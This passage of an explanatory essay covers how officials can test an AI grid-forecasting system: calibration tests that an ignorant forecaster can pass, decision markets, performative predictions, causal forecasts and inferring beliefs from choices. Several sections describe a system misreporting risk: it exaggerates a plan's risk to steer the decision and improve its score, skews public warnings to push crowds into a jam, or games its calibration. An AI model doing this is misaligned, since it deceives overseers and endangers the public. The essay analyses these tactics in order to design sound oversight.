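Suppose first that the opponent has to announce the process. The opponent may leave part of it to chance, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the whole year will be risky or safe. A random mixture of processes is itself a process, with a definite probability of an overload each evening given what has happened so far. The forecaster can calculate and state that probability. Since the test passes true forecasts with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the forecaster wins with at least that probability.

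John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in games of this kind, a forecaster that has to choose its method without knowing the process can do just as well as one that knows it, provided the players can randomise.

A simpler game shows how. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. If the second player announces a plan to show heads 70% of the time, the first player can show heads and win 70% of the time. Any plan shows one side at least half the time, so a first player who hears the plan can always win at least half the time. By the minimax theorem, the first player has a single strategy that does equally well without hearing the plan, which here is to toss the coin.

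The forecaster is in the same position. For every announced process, it has a method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε, so some single random mixture of methods passes with at least that probability whatever the process. For each possible sequence, there is a process that produces it with certainty, so the guarantee covers every sequence.

Hart points out that this step would be a mistake in ordinary logic. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The step is valid here because the players can randomise and the game meets certain mathematical conditions. Sandroni uses a version of the theorem by Ky Fan that allows infinitely many processes, and the test's fixed deadline helps satisfy that version's conditions.

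Keeping the test secret doesn't avoid the problem if the forecaster knows which tests the official might use. Foster and Vohra explain that the forecaster can treat the secret test as a random draw from the possible ones. A random draw from fair tests is also a fair test, so the theorem still applies.

### Assuming something about the grid

An official who already knows something about the grid doesn't need a test that is fair under every conceivable process. Suppose engineers are sure that a component fails independently each evening, with a fixed chance of either 1% or 5%. The official asks the system which it is, then counts the failures over 1,000 evenings. There should be about 10 failures if the chance is 1% and about 50 if it is 5%, so a cut-off of 25 would almost never reject a correct answer. However a system guesses, its chance of passing will be no better than 50% in at least one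 of the two cases.

This works only if the official refuses mixed answers. Suppose the system may claim that a coin toss at the start decided between the two rates. A forecaster who believed this would say 3% on the first evening and move towards 1% or 5% as evidence came in. If the official wants to pass this forecaster 95% of the time when a coin toss did decide the rate, the test must pass the same forecasts at least 90% of the time under each rate. A system that has no idea which rate applies could submit these forecasts and usually pass.

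Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove this more generally. If the permitted processes include all mixtures of one another and meet a further technical condition, a forecaster can pass without knowing which process is the true one. The processes the official permits still meet both conditions under a fairly strong assumption, such as that the order of the evenings makes no difference.

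Foster and Vohra describe a more practical restriction by Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein. It permits only processes that a forecaster can learn from data, and for which new evidence eventually has little effect on predictions about the distant future. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. Only a forecaster that knows the process can guarantee a pass. But the official may fail an honest forecaster if the grid behaves in a way the restriction excludes.

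### Asking for every forecast in advance

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed in 2006 that the forecaster should hand over its whole theory before the first evening, including what it would forecast after every possible history. Their test uses the theory to pick out a set of infinite sequences of outcomes. The theory assigns this set probability 1, and nearly all other theories, in a technical sense of "nearly all", assign it probability 0.

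Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008) that a test can stop ignorant forecasters from passing only if it uses predictions conditional on data not yet observed, including forecasts for histories that never happen. Shmaya shows that ignorant forecasters can pass essentially every test based only on the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, even if the test never ends.

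A human expert could hardly write down a forecast for every possible history, but an AI company could give the official a frozen copy of its system. The official could then ask the copy what it would have forecast after a week of overloads that never happened.

The remaining problem is how long it can take to expose an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni show that such a forecaster can pick any number of evenings in advance and, with high probability, avoid rejection for that long. This holds for every test that is unlikely to reject a true theory, including tests that examine the whole theory. Testing a frozen copy might eventually expose the forecaster, but the official cannot set a date by which that must happen.

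### Comparing two forecasters

The official has a better chance of detecting ignorance with two forecasters if one of them knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Anna passes an ordinary calibration test by always saying 10%. But on the evenings when she says 10% and Ben says 42%, overloads happen 42% of the time, so Ben passes this check and Anna fails.

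Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a different comparison, which amounts to asking which forecaster gave the outcomes a higher probability. Suppose Ben's probability q is the true one and a rival states p. Each evening, divide the probability the rival gave to what happened by the probability Ben gave to it, and multiply the results together. On average the next evening multiplies this ratio by

q × (p/q) + (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) = p + (1 − p) = 1

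The average factor is 1 whatever the rival forecasts, so no method based on past results can give the rival an expected gain over the truth. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A rival whose forecasts differ clearly from Ben's soon falls far behind. After 100 evenings, Anna's ratio would typically be about 1 to 60,000.

A rival can avoid detection by making nearly the same forecasts as Ben. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) states that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the two sets of forecasts are close. In the second case, the official can use either set.

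The two forecasters must not see each other's forecasts before they commit to their own. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that a forecaster who sees a rival's forecasts first can eventually beat the rival's Brier score by the rival's full calibration error. Calibration error made up 0.0158 of Clara's Brier score of 0.0802. Someone who knew nothing about the grid could get close to Ben's 0.0644 by copying her forecasts and correcting their exaggeration, and would then appear to be a better forecaster than Clara.

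The larger weakness is that the test assumes one forecaster is informed. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that two uninformed forecasters can both pass a comparative test without coordinating. Two AI systems that learned from the same five years of load records might agree closely about a crowd larger than any in the data and both be wrong. The official would do better to compare the system with a forecaster that has different evidence, such as an engineering model of the grid.

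### How hard is it to cheat?

Sandroni proved that a method for passing exists, but the forecaster may be unable to compute it. In 2009, Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test. Foster and Vohra explain that an ignorant forecaster could pass it only if it could factor large numbers efficiently. The tester reads the outcomes as a code for a number followed by a list of its factors, such as 15 followed by 3 and 5. If the list is correct, the forecaster fails unless it gave that list a high probability. Most computer scientists think that no ordinary computer can factor very large numbers efficiently.

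This offers the official little protection. Overloads don't encode the factors of large numbers, and the bookkeeping method that passes the calibration test is easy to run by hand. Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test much simpler than itself, and an AI system is far more complicated than any test of its calibration.

### Paying for forecasts

A contract can discourage an ignorant forecaster from taking part. Suppose the city pays a forecaster €1,000 times the amount by which its Brier score beats Anna's, charges it at the same rate if its score is worse, and adds a fee of €5 an evening. A forecaster that knows only that overloads happen on 10% of evenings can't expect to beat Anna, so it expects to lose €5 an evening and should decline. Ben expects to gain €25.60 − €5 = €20.60 and should accept.

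The contract also deters a forecaster who knows that the true probability is 10% every evening. The city already has Anna's forecasts and would gain nothing from this knowledge. Babaioff, Blumrosen, Lambert and Reingold put the general idea in the title of their 2011 paper, *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*. According to Foster and Vohra, the paper's approach also requires a set of permitted processes that leaves out some mixtures. Here the set must leave out 10%, because it is the average of Ben's two figures.

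A forecaster will choose as the city hopes only if it cares about money and has a realistic view of what it knows. The city could therefore offer the contract to the company that sells the grid system rather than to the system. The company's decision would show whether it expects its product to beat Anna, although an overconfident company might accept and lose money.

In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski try to protect the buyer without determining whether the forecaster knows anything. The buyer follows the forecasts during a grace period, then dismisses the forecaster if the average benefit, after payments, drops below what the buyer would have got without the forecasts. An informed forecaster gives the buyer nearly the full value of its knowledge, and an ignorant one leaves the buyer almost no worse off on average.

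This guarantee is for a buyer who cares only about the average over an unlimited future. One blackout barely changes an average over a million evenings, but the city has to pay €100 million when it happens. The contract works better for decisions with small, frequent losses, such as how much reserve power to buy each day.

### What a passed test is worth

Sandroni's theorem rules out a test that certifies any AI system's knowledge in a fixed time using only its forecasts and their outcomes, with no assumptions about the world. I don't think this should trouble officials much, because they rarely need such a test. Engineers know a lot about how grids fail, and officials mainly want to know whether the system's forecasts are better than the alternatives.

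A system's Brier score can show whether it knows anything, even though passing the test can't, because a system that balances its past errors is still penalized for forecasts far from the true probability. If such a system couldn't tell the risky evenings from the safe ones among those Anna and Ben forecast, its score would approach Anna's 0.090 and remain much worse than Ben's 0.0644.

Foster and Hart similarly say that we shouldn't be surprised that many human forecasters are calibrated, since calibration is so easy to achieve. They don't suggest that these forecasters balance their errors deliberately, and they add that forecasters also face stricter measures, such as the Brier score.

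An AI system could learn to balance its errors without anyone intending it. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its calibration, and the system can see its past results, the adjustments will favour balancing past errors as much as knowledge of the grid. The official could check for this by giving a frozen copy of the system the same evening's data with different records of past errors. If the forecast changes a lot with the record and very little with the size of the crowd, the system probably knows little about crowds. Some change with the record is reasonable, because an honest forecaster should also correct its figures when it learns that they have been too low.

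## Why are forecasts about the system's own actions harder to check?

Anna's and Ben's forecasts had no effect on the grid, so an official could compare every one of them with what happened. An optimiser predicts what each available plan would do, but the city carries out only one. The official can't check the forecasts for the rejected plans, although the choice depended on them as much as on the forecast for the chosen plan.

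### Two plans and one result

Suppose the system reports the blackout risk of two plans, and the official approves the plan with the higher expected value. The rerouting plan saves €2 million and has a 1% risk of a €100 million blackout, as the system correctly believes. The cautious plan saves €300,000 and has a 0.1% risk. The official grades the system by its Brier score on the approved plan.

| Risk the system reports for rerouting | Plan the official approves | System's expected Brier score | City's average gain |
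|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (honest) | Rerouting | 0.0099 | €1 million |
| 3% (exaggerated) | Cautious | 0.0010 | €200,000 |

At a reported risk of 3%, rerouting seems to lose €1 million, so the official turns it down. The system's expected score then becomes about ten times better, because the cautious plan is much easier to predict. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about forecasts that will be graded, and the rerouting forecast is never graded because the plan never runs. The official can't find the lie in the record, which covers only the cautious plan, and that plan causes blackouts exactly as often as the system predicted.

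An honest but mistaken system could leave the same record. If it really believed that rerouting had a 3% risk, the city would never run the plan, and the system would never learn that it was wrong. Underestimates of risk come to light sooner. If the system gives a 0.1% risk to a plan that really has a 5% risk, the official approves plans like it and some of them cause blackouts. A record of approved plans can therefore reveal that the system underestimates risk, but it provides very little evidence about whether the system overestimates it.

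### Decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets as a way to collect forecasts about alternative actions. People bet on the result of each possible action, the decision maker takes the action with the best prices, and the organiser cancels all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate the problem using the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The market pays the expert for improving on the current forecast for whichever investment the company makes, and nobody will trade after the expert.

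If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind. The expert hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so the expected payment is zero. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a payment of 2/9 for correcting the forecast for solar. The expert's knowledge about solar earns money only if the company chooses solar, so the expert has a reason to lie, even though the lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

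Othman and Sandholm showed that for any rule that picks an action deterministically from an expert's forecasts, such as choosing the action with the best forecast, no scoring method can make honesty about all the actions the expert's only best strategy. This is because changing the forecast for an action that won't be taken doesn't affect the expert's score unless it changes the decision.

### Giving every plan a chance

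Chen and colleagues repair the incentives by giving every action some chance of selection and dividing the score by that chance. If the official runs plan a with probability R(a), and S(a) is the expected score for the forecast about it, the system expects

R(1) × S(1)/R(1) + R(2) × S(2)/R(2) = S(1) + S(2)

The chances cancel out, so the system expects the same total as if the city could run both plans and grade both forecasts. It gains nothing by steering the choice. In the two-plan example, the honest reports have an expected total of 0.0109, while reporting 3% for rerouting raises it to 0.0113, which is worse. Chen and colleagues compare the official to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for the whole exam if any question might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for more.

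The drawback is that the official must sometimes run a plan that looks worse. If the official runs the cautious plan on one evening in 100, the city loses only €8,000 an evening on average. Running a plan with a 20% risk of a blackout equally often, like the one through the faulty relay, would cost an average of €190,000 an evening and cause about one extra blackout every 500 evenings.

The official can make the chance of drawing the dangerous plan as small as they like. At one in a million, the plan would cost about €19 an evening on average, and in theory the system would still have an incentive to be honest about it. But the system has to believe that the official will run a dangerous plan when the draw selects it. An official who drew that plan would be strongly tempted to draw again, and a system that expected this would have no reason to be honest about the plan.

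A small chance of picking a plan also produces little evidence about it. If the official picks a plan on one evening in 100, it would take 41 years to collect the 150 clean runs needed to support a claim that its risk is below 2%. So I think randomising is practical for choices such as how much reserve power to buy, but unacceptable for the plans whose forecasts the official most needs to check.

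### What the official can learn without randomising

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a decision maker can learn from an expert whose recommendation it always follows. They prove that payments that never reward a bad recommendation can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about which action is best and how much value to expect from it, but not about anything else that concerns the actions, such as the probability of a particular outcome.

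Rewarding accuracy about anything else encourages the expert to recommend actions that are easy to predict. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1/4 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so an expert who wants a high score will recommend the bad action.

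The payments that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose a share in tonight's plan pays €1 for every €1 million the city gains and costs its owner €1 for every €1 million the city loses. The company that built the grid system can buy a first share for 1 cent, a second for 2 cents, and so on. It will keep buying until the price reaches what it expects a share to pay, so it will buy 100 shares if it expects the plan to gain €1 million and 20 if it expects €200,000. The official can work out the company's expectation from the number of shares it buys, and the company wants the best plan because that makes its shares worth more.

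The official can't tell from the number of shares how the plan could go wrong. A 1% chance of a €100 million blackout and a 0.1% chance of a €1 billion blackout reduce the expected value by the same amount, so the company buys 100 shares in either case. The official can work out the probability of a blackout from the expected value if they already know what a blackout would cost, but not if blackout costs are heavy-tailed.

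Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that when a decision maker consults several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, except in special cases. This makes it hard to pay a critic for spotting a dangerous plan. A critic who had bet against the city's results would gain if the official approved a bad plan, so the critic would have a reason to keep quiet about its faults.

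So far the forecaster has cared only about its score or its payment. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with an expert who also has a stake in the decision. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the decision maker compensates the expert for whatever it loses when its preferred action isn't chosen. To use this method, the grid official would have to know how much the system gains from each plan, which is hard to find out when nobody is sure what the system is trying to achieve. The method also assumes that the action doesn't affect the forecast event, but the official's choice of plan affects the risk of a blackout.

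### Warnings that move the crowd

A forecast can also change an outcome directly when people hear it, which is called performative prediction. Suppose the system forecasts a 60% chance of a dangerous crush in the main square, the city publishes the warning, and enough people stay away to halve the risk. If the evening passes quietly, the official can't tell whether the warning prevented a crush or was wrong. The theory of scoring rules has usually excluded such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy did so explicitly in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event.

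Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. Such a forecast is a fixed point, because publishing it makes it true. If a crowd crush has a 60% chance without a warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the true chance by half a point, the fixed point is 40%.

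A forecaster may score better by avoiding the fixed point. Suppose public screens show the chance that the square's main exit will jam. People who expect a jam all leave early, which makes one more likely. The true chance is 0.4 times the published figure, plus 12 percentage points on a quieter evening or 48 on a packed one.

| Evening | Published forecast | True chance of a jam | Expected Brier score |
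|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter | 20% (honest) | 20% | 0.16 |
| Quieter | 0% | 12% | 0.12 |
| Packed | 80% (honest) | 80% | 0.16 |
| Packed | 100% | 88% | 0.12 |

On both evenings the false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. It also happens to make the crowd safer on the quieter evening, but on the packed evening the system improves its score by pushing people towards a jam.

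Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest. They also show that on a yes-or-no question scored by the Brier rule, this forecast misses the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. On the quieter evening, that limit is 0.4 × 50, or 20 percentage points, and the actual error is 12.

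If the influence is only 0.05, the limit falls to 2.5 points. An error that small wouldn't matter much for a warning about crowds, but it could easily reverse the official's decision about the grid plan, which breaks even at a blackout risk of 2%.

A different scoring rule can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as the official wants, provided the official knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the reward for accuracy would then vary enormously with the probability. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome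 by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. These simulations used randomly generated, linear influences, so the errors with real crowds could be larger or smaller.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. The model covers only yes-or-no questions and, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, only particular forms of influence.

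How a system learns may matter more than the scoring rule. Suppose developers adjust the system after each quieter evening to match the jam rate that followed its last forecast, without rewarding it for changing that rate. If its first forecast is 0%, its next three are 12%, 16.8% and 18.7%, and they approach the honest forecast of 20%.

An official could catch the false forecasts in the table by keeping an ordinary record of forecasts and outcomes, because jams would follow 12% of the forecasts of 0%. A record is less useful when any of several forecasts would be correct if the system made it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run, where a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make itself correct. A system that always chose 90% would be perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score as one that always chose 10%, but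 it would cause far more bank runs.

The city could instead keep some forecasts sealed until the evening is over, so that they can't influence anyone. The official would then learn how well the system predicts crowds that haven't heard a warning. But nobody would get a warning on those evenings, and the record still wouldn't show how people respond to one.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even when a forecast is honest and kept private, it can be good but the wrong kind for choosing an action. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event given that something else happens. A causal forecast is the probability of an event if someone takes a given action, with everything that doesn't depend on the action held fixed. An official choosing a plan needs a causal forecast, but checking forecasts against historical records mostly tests conditional ones.

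Suppose the operators run reserve generators mainly when they expect a storm, and running them halves the risk of an overload in any weather. The city has records for 10,000 evenings.

| Evenings | Overloads with the reserve running | Overloads without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Calm | 9 of 900 (1%) | 162 of 8,100 (2%) |
| All | 99 of 1,800 (5.5%) | 182 of 8,200 (2.2%) |

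Across all evenings, overloads are two and a half times as common when the reserve is running as when it is off. Storms create this pattern because they cause overloads and also lead the operators to run the reserve. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder. Running the reserve every evening, rather than never, would halve the overload rate from 3.8% of evenings to 1.9%.

A system that has no information about the weather and forecasts 5.5% with the reserve and 2.2% without it is perfectly calibrated on this record. If it chose actions using those forecasts, it would never run the reserve, and overloads would rise to 3.8%. The new record would show that 2.2% was too low, but not that the reserve would have helped. If the official instead tossed a coin to decide whether to run the reserve, storms would no longer affect the decision, and the difference in overloads with and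 without the reserve would show its true effect. Randomising can fix both the incentives and the confounding, but the official has to leave the reserve off during some storms.

A forecaster that knows the relevant confounders can also correct for them, here by comparing stormy evenings only with other stormy evenings. Astral Codex Ten reports forecasting researchers' suggestion that AI systems could do this by combining conditional forecasts for many different circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one company is trying something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

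The method depends on choosing the right variables. If the operators also respond to a transformer noise that nobody records, the correction won't account for that noise. Adding more variables can also make the answer worse. For example, if the system compares only evenings with the same line load after the generators start, the comparison will hide any benefit that comes from reducing that load.

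FutureSearch, which sells decision forecasts, claims in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* that its AI forecaster can produce causal forecasts when one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. Having the full context is probably the most important of these assumptions. If the forecaster already knows everything that could influence the official's choice, it learns nothing more about the weather or the transformer from the choice itself. But an outsider would have to check that the context is complete.

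Good results on ordinary questions don't guarantee good conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the questions asked. The post gives no figures, and the systems tested are now old. The researchers expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

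### Replaying a game with one change

The institute has since found a way to grade causal forecasts directly, using a simulated world it can copy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. After 60 turns, a forecaster receives a report on the game and predicts later events, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities on turn 240. The software then continues the game and scores the forecasts.

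The researchers test causal forecasts by copying a saved game, changing one thing and playing on from there. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they gave it 500 extra gold. They then compared the result of the altered game with two forecasts from the same model, one made with information about the change and one made without it.

Knowing about the change helped all nine models on average, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models therefore used some of the information correctly, but these figures don't show how close their forecasts came to the best possible forecast.

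A check with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". I think they are right, but the response seems to have made the model's forecasts much worse, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

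The researchers describe this part of the benchmark as a demonstration. They also suggest replaying each position many times with different random events, because a single result may be luck. In the reserve example, reliably detecting the difference between 1.9% and 3.8% would take about 1,200 replays with the reserve and 1,200 without. A simulator might run those in a day, but the same test on a real grid would take more than six years of randomised evenings.

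Replays can also show how a forecaster handles disasters that are rare in real records. In a companion analysis of the same kind of question, a model forecast the size of civilisations' treasuries 180 to 210 turns ahead. About half of the treasuries ended up below the level that the model had said they had only a 10% chance of falling below. A forecaster with that fault would badly underestimate the losses from a risky plan.

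It is less clear how well results from Freeciv carry over to the real world. Across 30 models, Brier scores on the game's ordinary questions correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data. This is some evidence of a shared skill, but it doesn't directly test causal forecasts. Freeciv also has fixed rules, and its computer-controlled players follow set routines. They don't read the forecasts, so the game can't show what happens when many people act on a warning.

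A grid operator could apply the same method to an engineering simulator and run every rejected plan in it. The official could then grade the system's forecasts about the alternatives and see whether it had exaggerated the risk of rerouting. But the simulator includes only what engineers know about the grid. If the system has detected a faulty relay that the engineers haven't, and correctly gives a plan a 20% risk of causing a blackout, that forecast will look wrong when compared with the simulator's results.

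## Can a system's beliefs be worked out from its choices?

An official who can't grade the system's forecasts about rejected plans can still examine its choices. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. The statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory on this idea in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, only one set of probabilities and one scale of values can explain them. For an AI system, those probabilities would be its operative confidence.

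### What a purchase reveals

Suppose the grid system pays €1 million for reserve power that is certain to prevent a blackout tonight. If p is the probability it gives to a blackout and L is the loss it expects from one, the purchase makes sense when

p × L ≥ €1 million

A system that counts a blackout as a €100 million loss must put the risk at 1% or more, while one that counts it as a €1 billion loss need only put it at 0.1%. If the official varied the price and found that the system buys at €1 million but never above it, that would give the exact product of p and L but leave p unknown.

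Comparing a system's purchases helps reveal its beliefs. Suppose it pays up to €1 million for protection against a transformer failure and up to €3 million for protection against a storm, and either would cause the same blackout. It then considers the storm three times as likely as the transformer failure, however much it minds blackouts. If it also knows from bench tests that the transformer fails on 1% of evenings, that one probability is enough to calculate that its loss from a blackout, L, is €100 million and its probability for the storm is 3%.

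The comparison fails if the system gives the two blackouts different weights. It might count the loss from an equipment failure three times over because the operator is liable for those. The same two purchases would then imply that it considers the storm nine times as likely. Economists call this state-dependent utility, and Savage's result assumes that it doesn't occur. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using evidence of what a person would choose if the probabilities were given. An official could stage such choices for an AI system in a simulator, as long as the system accepts the given probabilities and treats simulated blackouts like real ones.

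### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the system is good at pursuing whatever it wants. Suppose it leaves the reserve off on a dangerous evening. It may have underestimated the risk, known the risk and not cared, known and cared but miscalculated, or wanted a blackout.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. They model an agent as a reward function, which represents what the agent values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

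Three of the explanations that always fit are absurd. In one, the agent values nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the values are. In another, the agent values doing exactly what it does and is perfectly rational. In the third, it hates doing exactly what it does and always picks the action it likes least. More observation can't eliminate any of them, because all three would still fit even if the observer knew how the agent would act in every situation.

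Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of the agent's goals and biases is probably longer. There is also another explanation of nearly the same length as the realistic one, in which the goals are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it values.

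This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. Either way, the observer has to bring in assumptions that didn't come from the behaviour. People do this with each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that they often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. An official could assume that the grid system has the goals its developer trained it to have, although training doesn't guarantee that.

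### Finding the point where the system switches

An observer can work out much more about an agent's beliefs from its choices if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent is competent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision after somebody has changed its surroundings and told it about the change.

Suppose reserve power costs €1 million, and a line failure costs €100 million if the reserve is off. The official tells a copy of the grid system that there will be a storm with probability α, and raises α step by step. If the system believes that the line fails with probability q in a storm and never otherwise, it should start buying the reserve when

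α × q × €100 million = €1 million

If it starts buying at α = 20%, then q is 5%. The official set α and therefore knows it, so α has the same role as the transformer's failure rate in the earlier comparison.

Richens and Everitt repeat this step with many different changes and mixtures of changes. If the agent always makes the best decision, its choices reveal which of the variables that affect its score influence which others, and with what probabilities. The result holds for almost all decision problems of this kind. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the results vary but never their average.

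The recovered model is causal because the tester sets the variables. An agent that had learned only correlations, such as the one between reserve power and overloads in the last section, would decide badly once somebody changed what produces those correlations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) makes the same point with a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat runs the air conditioner and makes the room colder. The thermostat needs no model of the room because it works only while its surroundings stay the same.

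Real agents make mistakes, so the point at which they switch gives only a range for q. If the grid system's decisions can be up to €100,000 worse than the best one, a switch at α = 20% means that q is between 4.5% and 5.5%. If they can be up to €200,000 worse, the range is 4% to 6%. Richens and Everitt prove that when the agent's shortfall is small, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to it, though the method may then miss weak causal links altogether.

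A wrong assumption about the goal causes a larger error. If the system counts a line failure as a €50 million loss but the official assumes €100 million, a switch at 20% means that the system believes q is 10%, and the official's estimate will be off by a factor of two. The method also works only if the system switches. The language models in the exam experiment described earlier rarely declined to answer, even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points, so their choices showed no switching point.

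The theorem doesn't cover decisions that affect the events they are about. It covers buying the reserve, which limits the damage from a line failure without making the failure less likely, but not rerouting power, which affects whether the line fails. The theorem also assumes that the tester can ask for the agent's decision as often as necessary and get exact answers. One open problem Levine lists is how many decisions a tester would need if the agent sometimes varied its choice, so that each decision was only a sample.

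### One extraction, step by step

A system that reroutes power changes the grid it has to act on next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents like this, whose actions change the situations they face later. The agent is instructed to achieve a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. An agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves each goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability.

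Suppose the official wants to know what probability the system gives to a relay tripping during a certain switching operation. The official gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take action A first, then perform the operation ten times with at most k trips
- take action B first, then perform it ten times with more than k trips

The system's first action commits it to one of the two, so the official only has to see that action. The official asks with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. If the relay trips 30% of the time and the system knows it, the answers look like this.

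| k | Chance of at most k trips | Chance of more than k trips | System's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | B |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The system switches at k = 3, where the first option becomes more likely than the second. Only a probability between about 26% and 36% would make a perfect agent switch there. With 100 operations instead of ten, a switch at k = 30 would narrow the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%. The official can work out the system's whole model of how the grid responds by repeating the procedure for every action and every possible result.

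The relay never has to trip, because the official needs only the first action for each goal, and a frozen copy of the system can supply that without affecting the grid. This is a great advantage over a track record, which takes months of real evenings to build.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its failure rate is 40%, it could already choose A at k = 2, because 38% is just over 60% of the best available chance of 62%. Richens and colleagues prove that with N operations, the estimate differs from the true probability p by at most

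√[ p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ]

A longer goal can therefore offset a high failure rate. An agent that falls short by 90% needs ten times as many operations as a perfect agent for the same guarantee.

The goals have to involve several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 2% and 1% or 90% and 10%.

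They tested a simplified version of the method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did as badly as possible on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that, at least in a small environment, the method needs an agent to be competent on average rather than at every goal.

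### Rare events and hidden states

The method works worst for the probabilities that matter most to the grid official. If an operation causes a failure 1% of the time, the most likely result of ten operations is no failures, so the system chooses "at most zero" from the start. It would do the same if the risk were 0.1% or one in a billion. No failures remains the better bet until the goal includes 69 operations, when the chance of at least one failure passes 50%. For a risk of 0.1%, the goal would have to include 693 operations.

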